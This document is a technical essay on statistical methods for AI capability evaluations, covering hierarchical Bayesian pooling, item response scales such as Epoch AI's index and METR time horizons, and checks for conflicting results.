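HiBayES, the UK AI Security Institute's package, fits logit-normal and beta-binomial models to logs from Inspect, the institute's testing software. In Luettgau and colleagues' first example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an AI system from 2024, answered 1,257 coding items and 6,768 reasoning items. The statistical model treats the two domains' log-odds as draws from a normal distribution, with a half-normal prior of scale 0.1 on that distribution's spread. The estimated success rates were 0.47 for coding (95% interval 0.44 to 0.49) and 0.84 for reasoning (0.83 to 0.85).

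With so many items, partial pooling changed almost nothing. Conventional 95% intervals for the same rates and sample sizes would be 0.44 to 0.50 and 0.83 to 0.85. Luettgau and colleagues report that conventional error bars were much narrower than theirs and could mislead, but the conventional bars in their comparison extend only one standard error each way, for about 68% coverage. The hierarchical model has a clearer benefit for the overall score because it weighs the two domains about equally. A plain average over items would be about 0.78, because most items test reasoning.

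The prior on the spread is much tighter than the data warrant. It puts 95% of its probability below 0.2, while the two domains' log-odds have a standard deviation of about 1.3. Combining the two priors with the data gives a spread near 0.35. The tight prior has little effect on the estimates for the two domains, moving the coding estimate by about half a percentage point. But it would make a prediction for a third domain too confident, because that prediction depends directly on the spread.

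When suites are small, the prior dominates the estimates. With the published example's prior scale of 0.1, the estimates for the four invented suites are 0.44, 0.44, 0.45 and 0.46, almost the same as merging the suites, even though the observed rates range from zero to 60%. A half-normal prior with scale 1 would put suite 1 at roughly a quarter. An analyst with ten tasks per suite should therefore not copy the 0.1 scale. *Statistical Models*, in the HiBayES documentation, lists two- and three-level models with half-normal priors and a three-level alternative with exponential priors, so users have to check the scale whichever model they choose.

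Luettgau and colleagues also apply the method to GAIA, a benchmark of 165 tasks for AI agents. They describe it as a low-data setting because each AI system attempted each task only 10 times. But the data set contained 11,650 observations of four systems, so this case does not show how the method performs with a few dozen results in total.

The GAIA analysis shows why the choice of distribution matters. On most tasks a system either succeeded every time or failed every time, and a binomial model with the same success rate for similar tasks cannot reproduce that pattern. Luettgau and colleagues let each task's rate vary according to a beta distribution, which improved the model's score on a standard measure of predictive accuracy. Buran and Čadek, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, likewise found that a single concentration parameter markedly improved the fit on AIME 2025 and on Toolathlon,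 another agent benchmark. The best-scoring GAIA model also included the amount of reasoning each system was set to do. Its estimates suggest that more reasoning helped o3-mini at every difficulty level and o1 on all but the hard tasks.

### Judging whether two systems differ

Luettgau and colleagues compare AI systems by their 95% intervals. They treat two systems as different if the intervals do not overlap, and as equivalent in performance if the narrower interval lies wholly inside the wider one. If the intervals overlap only partly, they treat the result as inconclusive. They present the equivalence rule as an advantage over significance tests, which cannot provide evidence that two systems are equal.

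The rule fails when an interval is wide only because data are scarce. Suppose one system succeeds in 30 of 60 attempts and another in 1 of 4. With uniform priors, the first interval runs from 38% to 62% and the second from 5% to 72%. The first lies inside the second, so the rule treats the systems as equivalent. Running fewer tests makes this result more likely, which is dangerous when checking whether a new system is more capable than one already judged safe.

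The remedy is to calculate a posterior for the difference. For each draw of the sampler, the analyst subtracts one system's rate from the other's, and the results are draws from that posterior. In this example, the 95% interval for the difference runs from −23 to +48 percentage points, and there is an 80% probability that the first system is better. To test equivalence, the analyst has to choose a margin, the largest difference that would be unimportant. If the margin is 5 points, the probability that the two systems are equivalent is only about one in eight.

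Longjohn and colleagues also recommend intervals for the difference and warn that overlapping 95% intervals do not rule out a difference. In their simulation, two systems attempt three tasks with 200, 10,000 and 20,000 questions. System A answers half the questions in each task correctly, and so does system B, except on the smallest task, where it answers 115 of 200 correctly. The simulation sets B's true rate on that task to 52.5% and every other true rate to 50%. A bootstrap, which resamples the questions, gives an interval for A minus B of −5.9 to +1.0 points. The hierarchical model gives −2.1 to −0.3, and Longjohn and colleagues conclude that it correctly identifies B as better.

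That conclusion came from the priors, which carried as much weight as about 4,000 questions per task and had means of 50% for A and 52.5% for B. If both systems had priors of the same weight centred on 50%, the interval would run from about −1.0 to +0.7 points and include zero. A comparison between two systems should normally use the same prior for both, or the report should show how much of the difference the analyst assumed.

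### Simpler error bars and other low-budget methods

Evaluators have simpler tools for expressing uncertainty. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, introduced standard errors and significance tests to readers who had mostly compared single scores. The usual 95% interval is the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For the invented suite 4, this gives a usable interval of 37% to 63%. For suite 2, the interval runs from −5% to 45%, which includes impossible negative rates. For suite 1, it has no width because all five attempts failed, even though five failures don't prove that success is impossible. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, advise against such intervals for evaluations with fewer than a few hundred data points.

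A separate beta posterior for each suite fixes this by giving sensible intervals, and an analyst who wants only reliable error bars does not need a hierarchical model. The hierarchical model's extra assumptions are worthwhile when the analyst wants one suite's results to inform another's. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which introduces a statistics package called evalstats, describes Bayesian methods as attractive for small samples but does not adopt them, because users may struggle to choose priors, the computation is heavier, and some of the Bayesian intervals tested were wider than necessary.

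Other researchers use partial pooling to make good use of a limited budget. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) describes an evaluation that stops repeating a task once the system's results on it are consistent, and moves the remaining attempts to less predictable tasks. Some tasks therefore get far fewer attempts than others, but the hierarchical model keeps the combined estimate stable. *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026) borrows from small-area estimation, which survey statisticians use for districts with few respondents. The paper offers a way to choose between estimators using a single sample, and the resulting choice was as good as one made with separate samples for fitting and checking at the same total cost.

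When the goal is to estimate success over many attempts, the beta distribution can also describe how success rates vary across tasks within one suite. In *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026) fitted mixtures of up to four beta distributions to repeated attempts at mathematics and science questions. The data covered 104 pairs of AI system and benchmark, with 80 attempts at each task. Using 10 of those attempts per task, they estimated the probability that a system would succeed 60 times in a row. Their average error was 4.9 percentage points, compared with 12.0 for raising each task's observed success rate to the 60th power.

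The mixture's advantage depends on extrapolating to more attempts per task than were run. Once each task had as many attempts as the target quantity requires, direct estimates were more accurate, and Tironi and colleagues recommend them in that case. The mixture also doesn't make up for a shortage of tasks. With 30 tasks and five attempts at each, its 95% intervals were still 25 to 30 points wide.

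## Putting suites of different difficulty on one scale

The partial-pooling models above assume that the suites' true rates are exchangeable. But if suite A in the first invented example contained textbook flaws and suite B contained flaws that experienced testers had missed, an analyst would expect a lower success rate on B. Partial pooling would then understate the system's success rate on the textbook flaws and overstate it on the difficult ones.

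Raw rates mislead even more when testers have run different AI systems on different suites. Testers tend to give newer systems harder tasks because the old tasks have become too easy. If an older system scored 50% on an easy suite and a newer one scored 40% on a hard suite, an analyst comparing raw rates would wrongly rank the older system higher.

### Separating ability from difficulty

Item response models come from educational testing, where examiners have to compare pupils who sat different exams. The simplest is the *Rasch model*. It gives each AI system $s$ an ability $C_s$ and each suite or task $j$ a difficulty $D_j$, and it predicts the success probability $p_{sj}$ from the difference:

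$$\log\frac{p_{sj}}{1-p_{sj}} = C_s - D_j.$$

A system succeeds half the time on a suite whose difficulty equals its ability. One more unit of ability multiplies its odds of success (successes per failure) by about 2.7 on every suite. The logit-normal model is the special case with one AI system, whose ability is $\mu$.

A hierarchical version partially pools the difficulties. *Bayesian Consensus Calibration of Continuously Evolving IRT Item Banks* (2026), a paper on large collections of test questions, also describes *explanatory* item response models, which predict difficulty from known features of the questions. For suites of security tasks, the features might include program length and the number of steps in the exploit. The difficulties then need only be conditionally exchangeable, meaning that the analyst has no information beyond these features about which suite is harder.

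A suite's estimated difficulty reflects both its tasks and how the source ran them. If an academic group gave every system a small token budget, the suite will look harder than it would with a larger budget.

### How a shared system links two suites

The AI system in the first invented example succeeded in 14 of 20 attempts on suite A and 3 of 10 on suite B. Suppose an older system has results only from suite A and a newer one only from suite B.

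| AI system (invented) | Suite A | Suite B | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | 10 of 20 | not tested | 0.00 |
| Original | 14 of 20 | 3 of 10 | 0.85 |
| Newer | not tested | 4 of 10 | 1.29 |

The original system links the suites. Its odds of success are 14 to 6 on A and 3 to 7 on B, so moving from A to B divides the odds by 5.4, a difference in difficulty of 1.69 log-odds units. If A's difficulty is set to zero, B's is 1.69. The newer system's log-odds on B are −0.41, so its ability is 1.69 − 0.41, or about 1.29. The model predicts that the newer system would succeed on 78% of attempts at A and the older system on 16% of attempts at B. The newer system is more able than the older one, although its raw success rate is lower.

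This ranking is uncertain because the systems made so few attempts. With flat priors and a normal approximation, the 95% interval for the newer system's lead over the older one runs from −1.0 to 3.6 units, and the probability that it leads is 87%. More than half of the variance comes from the original system's two results. If the older and newer systems each made ten times as many attempts, with the same success rates, the interval would still run from −0.4 to 3.0. Testing another system on both suites, or the older one on B, would strengthen the link between the suites.

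The calculation also assumes that B is harder than A by the same amount for every system. If the developer had trained the original system on tasks like those in A, the gap in difficulty would look too large and the model would overestimate the newer system's ability. To check this assumption, the analyst needs at least two systems that were tested on both suites, so that their gaps can be compared.

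Suppose a fourth system makes a very large number of attempts at a new suite, E, and succeeds in half of them. Nobody has tested this system on any other suite or any other system on E. The result shows that the system's ability equals E's difficulty, but an able system on a hard suite would produce the same 50% as a weak system on an easy one. If both quantities have normal priors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the posterior for E's difficulty has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.71, and further attempts by this system can't reduce that standard deviation. An analyst who expected the system to be strong and set its prior mean to 2 would put E's difficulty at 1 from the same data, so the choice of prior alone determines where E sits relative to A and B.

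To check a larger collection, the analyst can draw every system and suite as a point and every result as a line between two points. The data support comparisons only between points connected by a chain of lines, and those comparisons are imprecise if the chains are long or few. For example, the web page *Epoch AI* reports that Anthropic has its own version of a public capability index, which uses hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks and overlaps so little with public data that its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones.

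Some shared results add almost no information about how two suites compare in difficulty. If a system fails every task on one suite, the data put a lower limit on that suite's difficulty but no upper limit. A suite is informative only about systems near its own level. For instance, *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) found that most tasks in its reasoning benchmark separated middling systems very well, but none distinguished much weaker systems particularly well.

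### Epoch AI's common scale

The research group Epoch AI has applied this idea to public benchmark results. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, modelled the score of AI system $m$ on benchmark $b$ as

$$\text{score}(m,b)=\sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)\big),$$

where $\sigma(x)=1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns log-odds into a proportion. The slope $\alpha_b$ is an addition to the Rasch model. It is large when a benchmark's tasks are all of similar difficulty, so that scores rise steeply once systems reach that level.

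The data were 1,324 scores for 179 AI systems on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Many different sets of parameters would fit these scores equally well, because adding the same constant to every ability and difficulty changes no prediction, and neither does doubling all the slopes while halving the abilities and difficulties. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has an ability of 2.65, so their predicted scores on WinoGrande are 83% and 93%. On an invented benchmark with difficulty 2 and slope 3, their predicted scores would be 23% and 88%.

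The curve explained 86% of the variance in scores, with a typical error of about 10 percentage points. A straight line cut off at 0% and 100% did about as well. The fit was better for benchmarks with more scores, with an average of 81% of the variance explained for those with more than 40 scores and 71% for those with more than 25.

Although this model resembles a hierarchical one, Ho and colleagues fitted it by penalised least squares. The method minimises the squared prediction errors plus a penalty on large parameter values:

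$$\sum_{m,b}\big(\text{score}(m,b)-\sigma(\alpha_b(C_m-D_b))\big)^2+\lambda\sum_i w_i^2,$$

where the $w_i$ are the parameters and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. If the errors are normal with standard deviation $s$, the minimum is also the peak of the Bayesian posterior under normal priors with mean zero and variance $s^2/\lambda$. The result is a single point rather than a distribution. Ho and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.1, whereas a hierarchical model would estimate the strength of the pooling from the data. Their error bars show how far they could move one ability before the total error grew by 5%, so they are not credible intervals.

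The method also has no direct way to allow for small tests, because it uses percentages rather than counts. A score from 30 questions carries as much weight as one from 16,000. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would double its influence. *Balance of Benchmarks* (2026) addresses this by comparing written descriptions of the benchmarks and giving less weight to benchmarks whose content closely resembles that of others.

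For dangerous-capability evaluation, the most important limitation is that Ho and colleagues dropped every system with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. When they relaxed this rule, most estimates hardly changed, but more systems received implausibly high or low abilities. The rule would exclude a newly released system with three results from security suites, which is the kind of system an evaluator cares about. A hierarchical model could keep that system and give its ability a wide uncertainty interval.

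Epoch AI has since added Bayesian modelling to the live version of its index, the Epoch Capabilities Index. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) also kept sparsely tested systems in a similar model of 782 systems and 64 benchmarks. The standard errors of the ability estimates ranged from 0.03 to 3.3, and the number of scores per system explained much of the variation. The errors were smallest for the most capable systems, because developers and leaderboards test those most often.

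New, hard benchmarks are also difficult to place on the scale, because most systems score close to zero on them, where the curve is nearly flat. Ho and colleagues think their model overestimates the difficulty of these benchmarks. Many dangerous-capability suites are hard by design, so the same bias could make a system look further from succeeding at them than it is.

### What one ability number leaves out

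Ho and colleagues' prediction errors show where a single ability is not enough to predict a system's scores. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which tests work with images, Gemini systems did better than predicted and several Claude systems did worse. Ho and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that Anthropic optimises its systems more for programming and Google DeepMind more for images. They also cite their colleague Greg Burnham, who analysed nearly the same data and found a second dimension that combined strong programming with weak vision and mathematics.

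Such errors matter when the analyst uses general ability to predict a missing score. If a system is unusually good at programming and nobody has tested it on a security suite, a prediction from its overall ability may well be too low. The prediction interval would also be too narrow, because the model does not allow for such specialisation.

More elaborate curves do not solve this problem. *Messier* (Krsteski, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) fitted a Rasch model to task-level results from 30 agent benchmarks. Across 74 systems, the model's ranking agreed well with Epoch's (rank correlation 0.84, where 1 would mean identical order). Adding a slope for each task left the ranking almost unchanged (correlation 0.99), so an analyst with sparse data can often start without separate slopes.

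Two scales can rank systems in the same order but disagree about the distances between them. Zhu's scale relied on ten benchmarks to connect older systems with newer ones, and six of them behaved differently for systems released in different years, possibly because some systems had trained on the questions. Removing the six hardly changed the ranking (rank correlation 0.998), but it did change the spacing. As a result, Zhu's estimate of how fast the price of AI services falls at constant ability dropped from 59% to 32% a year. Lewis (2026), in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, likewise argues that modelling assumptions determine the intervals on Epoch's index, so equal steps need not be equal gains in capability. Judging how close a system is to a danger threshold requires the distances as well as the order.

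### Human working time as a scale

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, measures ability in units that are easier to interpret. Its *time horizon* is the length of task, in human expert time, at which an AI system succeeds with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR asks software engineers to attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed. For 29% of tasks this produced no valid time, so METR used an expert's value instead. AI systems then attempt the same tasks, and METR models their success as

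$$\log\frac{p_s(T)}{1-p_s(T)}=C_s-\beta_s\log_2 T,$$

where $T$ is the human time. This is an item response model in which the logarithm of human time replaces difficulty. The 50% horizon is the time at which the right-hand side equals zero, $2^{C_s/\beta_s}$. For GPT-4 it is about 4 minutes.

Human time could link two suites that share no AI system, since it places their tasks on one scale in advance. This works only if human time predicts difficulty for AI systems in the same way on both suites. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) notes that METR found only a low correlation between human time and AI success on video-understanding tasks, and that another group found the same for a broad range of economically relevant work.

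Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 228 software tasks and 26 AI systems. They estimated each task's difficulty instead of assuming that it rises in a straight line with log human time. In their fuller model the log-odds of success are $C_s-\beta D_i$, with

$$D_i=f(\log_2 T_i)+u_{F(i)}+e_i.$$

The smooth curve $f$ converts human time into difficulty, $u_{F(i)}$ is an effect shared by all tasks in the same family, and $e_i$ is specific to the task.

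The 228 tasks belong to only 79 families. If AI systems are poorly suited to one family, all its tasks will look hard, so ten tasks from one family provide less evidence than ten unrelated tasks. METR had handled this by giving less weight to tasks in large families. Nguyen and Fithian estimate how much families differ, just as a partial-pooling model estimates the spread between suites. They include this extra variation when predicting results for a task from a new family.

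The model also allows a system's repeated runs on the same task to have similar outcomes. If runs were independent and METR's type of curve gave the right probabilities, about 60% of these sets of runs would be all successes or all failures. The actual figure was 83%. Part of the excess arises because tasks with the same human time differ in difficulty, which $u_{F(i)}$ and $e_i$ can absorb. To account for the rest, Nguyen and Fithian add a correlation $\rho$ between runs, which gives a beta-binomial model with concentration $k=(1-\rho)/\rho$.

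For estimating the average success rate over tasks of a given difficulty, $n$ correlated runs of one task are worth only

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent attempts. If $\rho$ were 1/3, ten runs would be worth 2.5 attempts, and no number of runs would be worth more than three. An evaluator with a fixed budget would then usually learn more from new tasks than from more runs of the old ones.

The estimated curve is close to a straight line overall but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Tasks in that range are about equally hard for AI systems, so improving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than improving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

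Nguyen and Fithian tested their models by repeatedly fitting them to four fifths of the families and predicting results on the rest. They compared the models with a version of METR's method in which all systems share one slope, which beat METR's original on 11 of 12 accuracy measures. Both of their models, one with only the new curve and one that also includes family effects and correlated runs, beat that version on all 12. Much of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For most individual systems the gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and for the strongest systems the old and new curves were nearly the same. The reanalysis therefore changes estimates of past AI progress more than it changes estimates for the latest systems in the data.

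Nguyen and Fithian fitted this hierarchical structure by maximum likelihood, which finds the parameter values that make the data most probable and uses no priors. That is reasonable with 79 families, but with four suites, maximum likelihood can estimate the between-suite spread as exactly zero and ignore the uncertainty in that estimate. An analyst with so few suites should keep the structure but add a prior for the spread.

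### Inferring several abilities from task demands

An AI system may fail to exploit a flaw because it can't find the flaw or because it can't write a working exploit. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) separates such causes with a *measurement layout*, a Bayesian network that connects the demands of each task to several abilities of the system. The paper applies this method to software agents that search for rewards in a simulated 3D arena.

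The first application used 69 tasks from a competition with 68 agents. For each task, the researchers recorded the reward's size, its distance, and whether it was to the left, right or behind the agent. The layout gave each agent a navigation ability, a visual ability, a bias towards left or right, and a noise level. It multiplied the probability of seeing the reward by the probability of reaching it, because good eyesight cannot make up for poor navigation.

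A measurement layout can estimate a single agent's abilities without results from other agents. It measures navigation ability in the same units as the distance to the reward, so the recorded task demands fix the scale. The layout needs reliable descriptions of the tasks, whereas the Rasch model needs results from several systems to distinguish an able system from an easy suite.

The estimates were still imprecise. One agent, which succeeded on 54% of the tasks, had an estimated navigation ability of 2.5 (standard deviation 1.1) on a scale from 0 to 5.3, and an estimated visual ability of 0.92 (standard deviation 0.44) on a scale from 0 to 1.9. Even so, when Burden and colleagues held back a fifth of the tasks, the layout predicted the results on those tasks better than an agent's overall success rate did, for agents with success rates between 20% and 70%.

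In a second experiment, one team invented 30 agents with known abilities and simulated their results on tests of object permanence, the understanding that hidden objects still exist. Another team, which did not know the abilities, tried to infer them from the results. It described about 75% of the agents correctly, but it could not detect agents that imitated the skill with a trick, such as going to the place where the reward was last visible. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error in estimating object permanence was 0.28 across all 30 agents and 0.13 for the 13 agents built only from features in the layout.

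Leaving a feature out of the layout can lead to wrong conclusions. One agent understood hidden objects only in tasks with cups, but the layout did not record the type of task. The cup tasks were also the only object-permanence tasks without platforms, so the second team concluded that the agent lacked object permanence and also had trouble with platforms. Security suites could have the same problem. If every long program also requires a multi-step exploit, evaluators cannot tell from failures on those tasks whether the system struggled with the program's length or with the exploit.

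### How much data extra abilities need

We can estimate an extra ability only if some tasks depend on it more than others, that difference does not coincide with some other feature, and there are enough results from each kind of task. Burden and colleagues warn that inferring many parameters at once takes many tasks, and recommend starting with subsets that isolate one ability.

Zhu could not determine whether ability had one dimension or several, even with results from 782 systems, because too few of them had taken the same benchmarks. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026) gives each system four abilities, including scientific knowledge and skill at acting as an agent. Four of its ten fitting runs reached a different solution from the other six, and the two solutions' forecast dates for matching groups of humans differed by between a few months and several years. Analysts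 whose runs disagree like this should report both solutions or use a simpler model, since averaging one run's draws would hide the disagreement.

*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) used much richer data, with answers to individual questions from more than 4,000 AI systems on six benchmarks. It compared six structures by how well each predicted held-back answers, on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A single general ability scored 0.90, and adding a separate ability for each benchmark raised the score to 0.95. Letting the benchmark-specific abilities correlate gave the best result on a conventional measure of fit, but lowered the score on held-back answers to 0.77. Hardy and colleagues also caution that many of the systems were modified copies of a few originals, so they provided less evidence than 4,000 independent systems would have.

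For a handful of suites, a cautious version of the structure that worked best is a general ability plus a small deviation for each pairing of system and suite:

$$\log\frac{p_{sj}}{1-p_{sj}}=C_s-D_j+v_{sj},\qquad v_{sj}\sim\text{Normal}(0,\omega^2).$$

The deviation $v_{sj}$ allows a system to be unusually good or bad at one suite, and $\omega$ controls how large these deviations tend to be. The analyst cannot estimate $\omega$ from the three-system example, because three abilities and one difference in difficulty already fit its four results exactly. The analyst therefore has to choose a prior for $\omega$ or try several values. If $\omega$ is 0.5, the interval for the newer system's lead over the older one widens to between −1.7 and 4.3 units, and the probability that it leads falls from 87% to 80%.

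## Detecting results that conflict

A hierarchical model can fit almost any set of results, because a larger between-suite spread can account for disagreement between suites. The analyst therefore needs to check separately whether each result is plausible given the others.

### Noise, variation and conflict

Suites can disagree because of sampling noise or because their true rates vary, as the common distribution allows. A result *conflicts* with the others only if it is improbable even after the model accounts for both.

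*Identifying outliers in Bayesian hierarchical models* (Marshall and Spiegelhalter, 2007) makes a similar distinction for hospitals. It calls a hospital "extreme" if its death rate is merely in the tail of the common distribution. If the rate lies beyond the distribution's reasonable tails, it calls the hospital "divergent", and only then is the result a reason to doubt the model.

Whether results conflict depends on how much variation the statistical model allows for. *BenchBrowser* (Diddee, Yauney et al., 2026) ranked AI systems by their answers to questions about Hinduism. Systems that ranked first on multiple-choice questions could drop nearly to the bottom when the task was to complete a passage of text. These rankings conflict if the analyst assumes that both formats measure the same knowledge, but the difference is ordinary variation if the analyst expects the format to matter.

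The rest of this section adds a fifth suite to the example that introduced the beta-binomial model. In the first four suites, the AI system succeeded in 0 of 5, 2 of 10, 6 of 10 and 30 of 60 attempts. Suppose it succeeded in 9 of 10 attempts in the fifth.

### Heterogeneity statistics and residual plots

The quickest check is a *heterogeneity statistic*, a single number for how much the results differ. Cochran's $Q$ compares each suite's observed rate $\hat p_j$ with the merged rate $\bar p$:

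$$Q=\sum_{j=1}^{J}\frac{n_j(\hat p_j-\bar p)^2}{\bar p(1-\bar p)}.$$

If the $J$ suites all had the same true rate, $Q$ would average about $J-1$. For the original four suites $Q$ is 8.1, and noise alone would produce a value at least that large about 4% of the time. The fifth suite raises $Q$ to 15.4, a level noise alone would reach about 0.4% of the time. These probabilities are rough because the usual chi-squared approximation is poor for such small counts. Medical researchers often report $I^2=(Q-(J-1))/Q$, the estimated share of the variation that noise does not explain. Adding the fifth suite raises $I^2$ from 63% to 74%.

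$Q$ tests whether the true rates are equal, which a partial-pooling model does not assume. A large value is a reason not to merge the suites, but it does not show which suite, if any, conflicts with the others. An overall statistic can also miss a single bad result among many good ones. Marshall and Spiegelhalter calculated a different overall statistic for 12 hospitals by measuring how surprising each hospital's results were and summing the squares of those measurements. The total was 12.9, close to the 12 expected by chance, even though one hospital was an extreme outlier.

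A residual plot shows each suite separately. The standardised residual is the distance between the observed rate and the common mean, divided by the standard deviation that the model predicts for that distance:

$$r_j=\frac{\hat p_j-m}{\sqrt{m(1-m)\,\dfrac{k+n_j}{n_j(k+1)}}}.$$

If $m$ is 0.3 and $k$ is 10, the residuals of the original four suites are −1.3, −0.5, 1.5 and 1.3, and the fifth suite's residual is 3.1. Plotting residuals against the token budget, the date or the source can also reveal patterns that aren't visible in any single residual, such as one source whose results are all high.

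Residuals are less reliable when suites are small. Under a normal curve, a residual of 3.1 or more has a probability of 0.001, but the exact probability here is about five times larger. The analyst should also measure residuals from the observed rates, because partial pooling would shrink the fifth suite's estimate from 90% to 60%, halving its distance from the common mean. Marshall and Spiegelhalter warn that such shrinkage can mask divergent results.

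### Leaving one source out

A more reliable check removes a source's results, fits the model to the rest, and predicts what was removed. If a source contributed two suites, both should go, because they may share the same scaffold or the same mistake. For a single suite, the predicted distribution of the count is

$$p(y_j^{\text{rep}}\mid y_{-j})=\iint p(y_j^{\text{rep}}\mid m,k)\;p(m,k\mid y_{-j})\,dm\,dk,$$

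where $y_{-j}$ is all the other evidence and $p(y\mid m,k)$ is the beta-binomial probability given earlier. The analyst then finds the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one.

Suppose first that $m=0.3$ and $k=10$ are known, so that the common distribution is Beta(3, 7). The probability of exactly 9 successes in 10 attempts is 0.0042 and the probability of 10 is 0.0007, so the probability of 9 or more is about 0.0049. An analyst who checks five suites has five chances to find a surprising result. The probability that at least one of five independent checks gives a probability this low is $1-(1-0.0049)^5$, or about 0.024, so the result still looks like a conflict after accounting for the number of checks.

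In practice the analyst has to estimate $m$ and $k$ from the other four suites. With the same priors as before (uniform for $m$, and $k$ equal to 2, 10 or 50), the probability of 9 or more successes rises from 0.005 to about 0.05. Correcting for five suites raises it to about 0.22, which is unremarkable. Even 10 out of 10 would have a corrected probability of about 0.10. Four small suites constrain the common distribution so weakly that almost no result from a fifth suite of ten attempts could conflict with them.

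Whether a result counts as a conflict therefore depends largely on the prior for the spread. The probability of 9 or more successes is 0.12 if $k$ is 2 and 0.009 if $k$ is 50. An analyst who reports a conflict should also report how that finding changes with this prior.

Marshall and Spiegelhalter applied the check to data from a public inquiry into children's heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary in England. Between 1991 and 1995, 41 of Bristol's 143 operations on infants (29%) ended in death, compared with 11% at the other 11 hospitals combined. With Bristol left out, the probability of at least 41 deaths was 0.002 under the model. (For counts, they include only half the probability of the exact result observed, which makes the check slightly less conservative.) The probability fell to 0.00001 with a half-normal prior of scale 0.1, which assumes the hospitals are very similar. The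 published HiBayES example uses the same prior.

They then divided all the counts by ten, which left Bristol with 4 deaths in 14 operations. The death rate was still 29%, but the probability rose to 0.056. Many dangerous-capability suites are about this small. Laboratories that compare measurements face the same difficulty. *Set-valued data analysis for interlaboratory comparisons* (2025) analyses a comparison of French laboratories that test electromagnetic equipment. The hierarchical model's posterior was too wide to establish whether one laboratory was biased.

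Leaving out one source at a time can also miss two sources that are wrong in the same direction, because each makes the other look plausible. If a sixth suite also reported 9 of 10, the fifth would no longer stand out. The checks are also not independent, since every suite helps to predict all the others. *LOO-PIT predictive model checking* (Tesso and Vehtari, 2026) proves that this dependence matters in small samples. Standard tests of whether a whole set of such checks looks right assume independence, so they detect a faulty model less often than they should. For a single surprising suite, the analyst can multiply its probability by the number of suites. This correction is valid whether or not the checks are independent, and for the fifth suite it also gives 0.024 when $m$ and $k$ are known.

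### Why an outlier hides itself

Refitting the model without each source in turn can be slow, so analysts often use the model they have already fitted to all the data. The *mixed predictive p-value* is the best-known check of this kind:

1. Fit the model to all the suites, including the suspicious one.
2. Draw $m$ and $k$ from their posterior.
3. Draw a new true rate from the common distribution with that $m$ and $k$.
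4. Simulate a count for a suite of the same size.
5. Repeat many times and record how often the simulated count is at least as extreme as the observed one.

This check differs from an ordinary *posterior predictive check* because it simulates from the new rate in step 3 instead of the suite's own estimated rate. An ordinary check is almost useless for finding outliers, because the suspicious result has already pulled that estimate towards itself. *Mixed predictive replication for hierarchical models*, in the documentation for the widely used statistics program Stan, describes how to program the mixed version for a logit-normal model.

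The mixed check still uses the suspicious result to estimate the common distribution. Including the fifth suite raises the posterior probability that $k$ is 2, the widest spread considered, from 33% to 67%. A wider common distribution makes extreme rates more likely, so 9 out of 10 looks less surprising. Including Bristol likewise raised the estimated spread between hospitals from 0.19 to 0.40 on the logit scale.

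| How the model predicts the suspicious result | Fifth suite, 9 of 10 (invented) | Bristol |
|---|---|---|
| Result left out of the fit | 0.05 | 0.002 |
| Mixed check, result included | 0.13 | 0.024 |
| Posterior predictive check, result included | 0.40 | 0.23 |

The problem is worse with few suites. For a normal model with equally sized groups and a known spread, Marshall and Spiegelhalter show that including the suspicious group multiplies its squared standardised discrepancy by $(J-1)/(J+1)$. This factor is 0.85 for 12 groups and 0.67 for 5, before counting any inflation of the spread. They recommend screening with the mixed check first, then refitting without whatever looks suspicious. With five suites, refitting takes seconds, so the analyst can skip the screening. For large models, *Fast and accurate Bayesian model criticism and conflict diagnostics using R-INLA* (2017) replaces the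 repeated sampling with a faster numerical approximation.

None of these checks shows whether the conflict comes from the whole suite or only a few of its tasks. Three unusually easy tasks could raise a score from 6 of 10 to 9 of 10, so the analyst also needs the results for each task.

### Node-splitting

A model that links several suites and AI systems can estimate the same quantity both directly, from tests of it, and indirectly, through the links. *Node-splitting* compares the two estimates. Marshall and Spiegelhalter developed it for hierarchical models, and Dias and colleagues applied it in 2010 to networks of medical trials that compare treatments indirectly. *Conflict Diagnostics in Directed Acyclic Graphs, with Applications in Bayesian Evidence Synthesis* (Presanis, Ohlssen and colleagues, 2013) extended it to any quantity in a model.

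The analyst first estimates the quantity θ from the direct evidence alone, with a prior weak enough to have little influence. For a success rate, Presanis and colleagues use Beta(½, ½). The analyst then estimates θ from all the other evidence, and repeatedly draws one value from each posterior. If $h$ is a suitable transformation, such as the log-odds, each pair of draws gives a difference $\delta=h(\theta_{\text{indirect}})-h(\theta_{\text{direct}})$. The conflict p-value is

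$$c=2\min\{\Pr(\delta>0),\;\Pr(\delta<0)\}.$$

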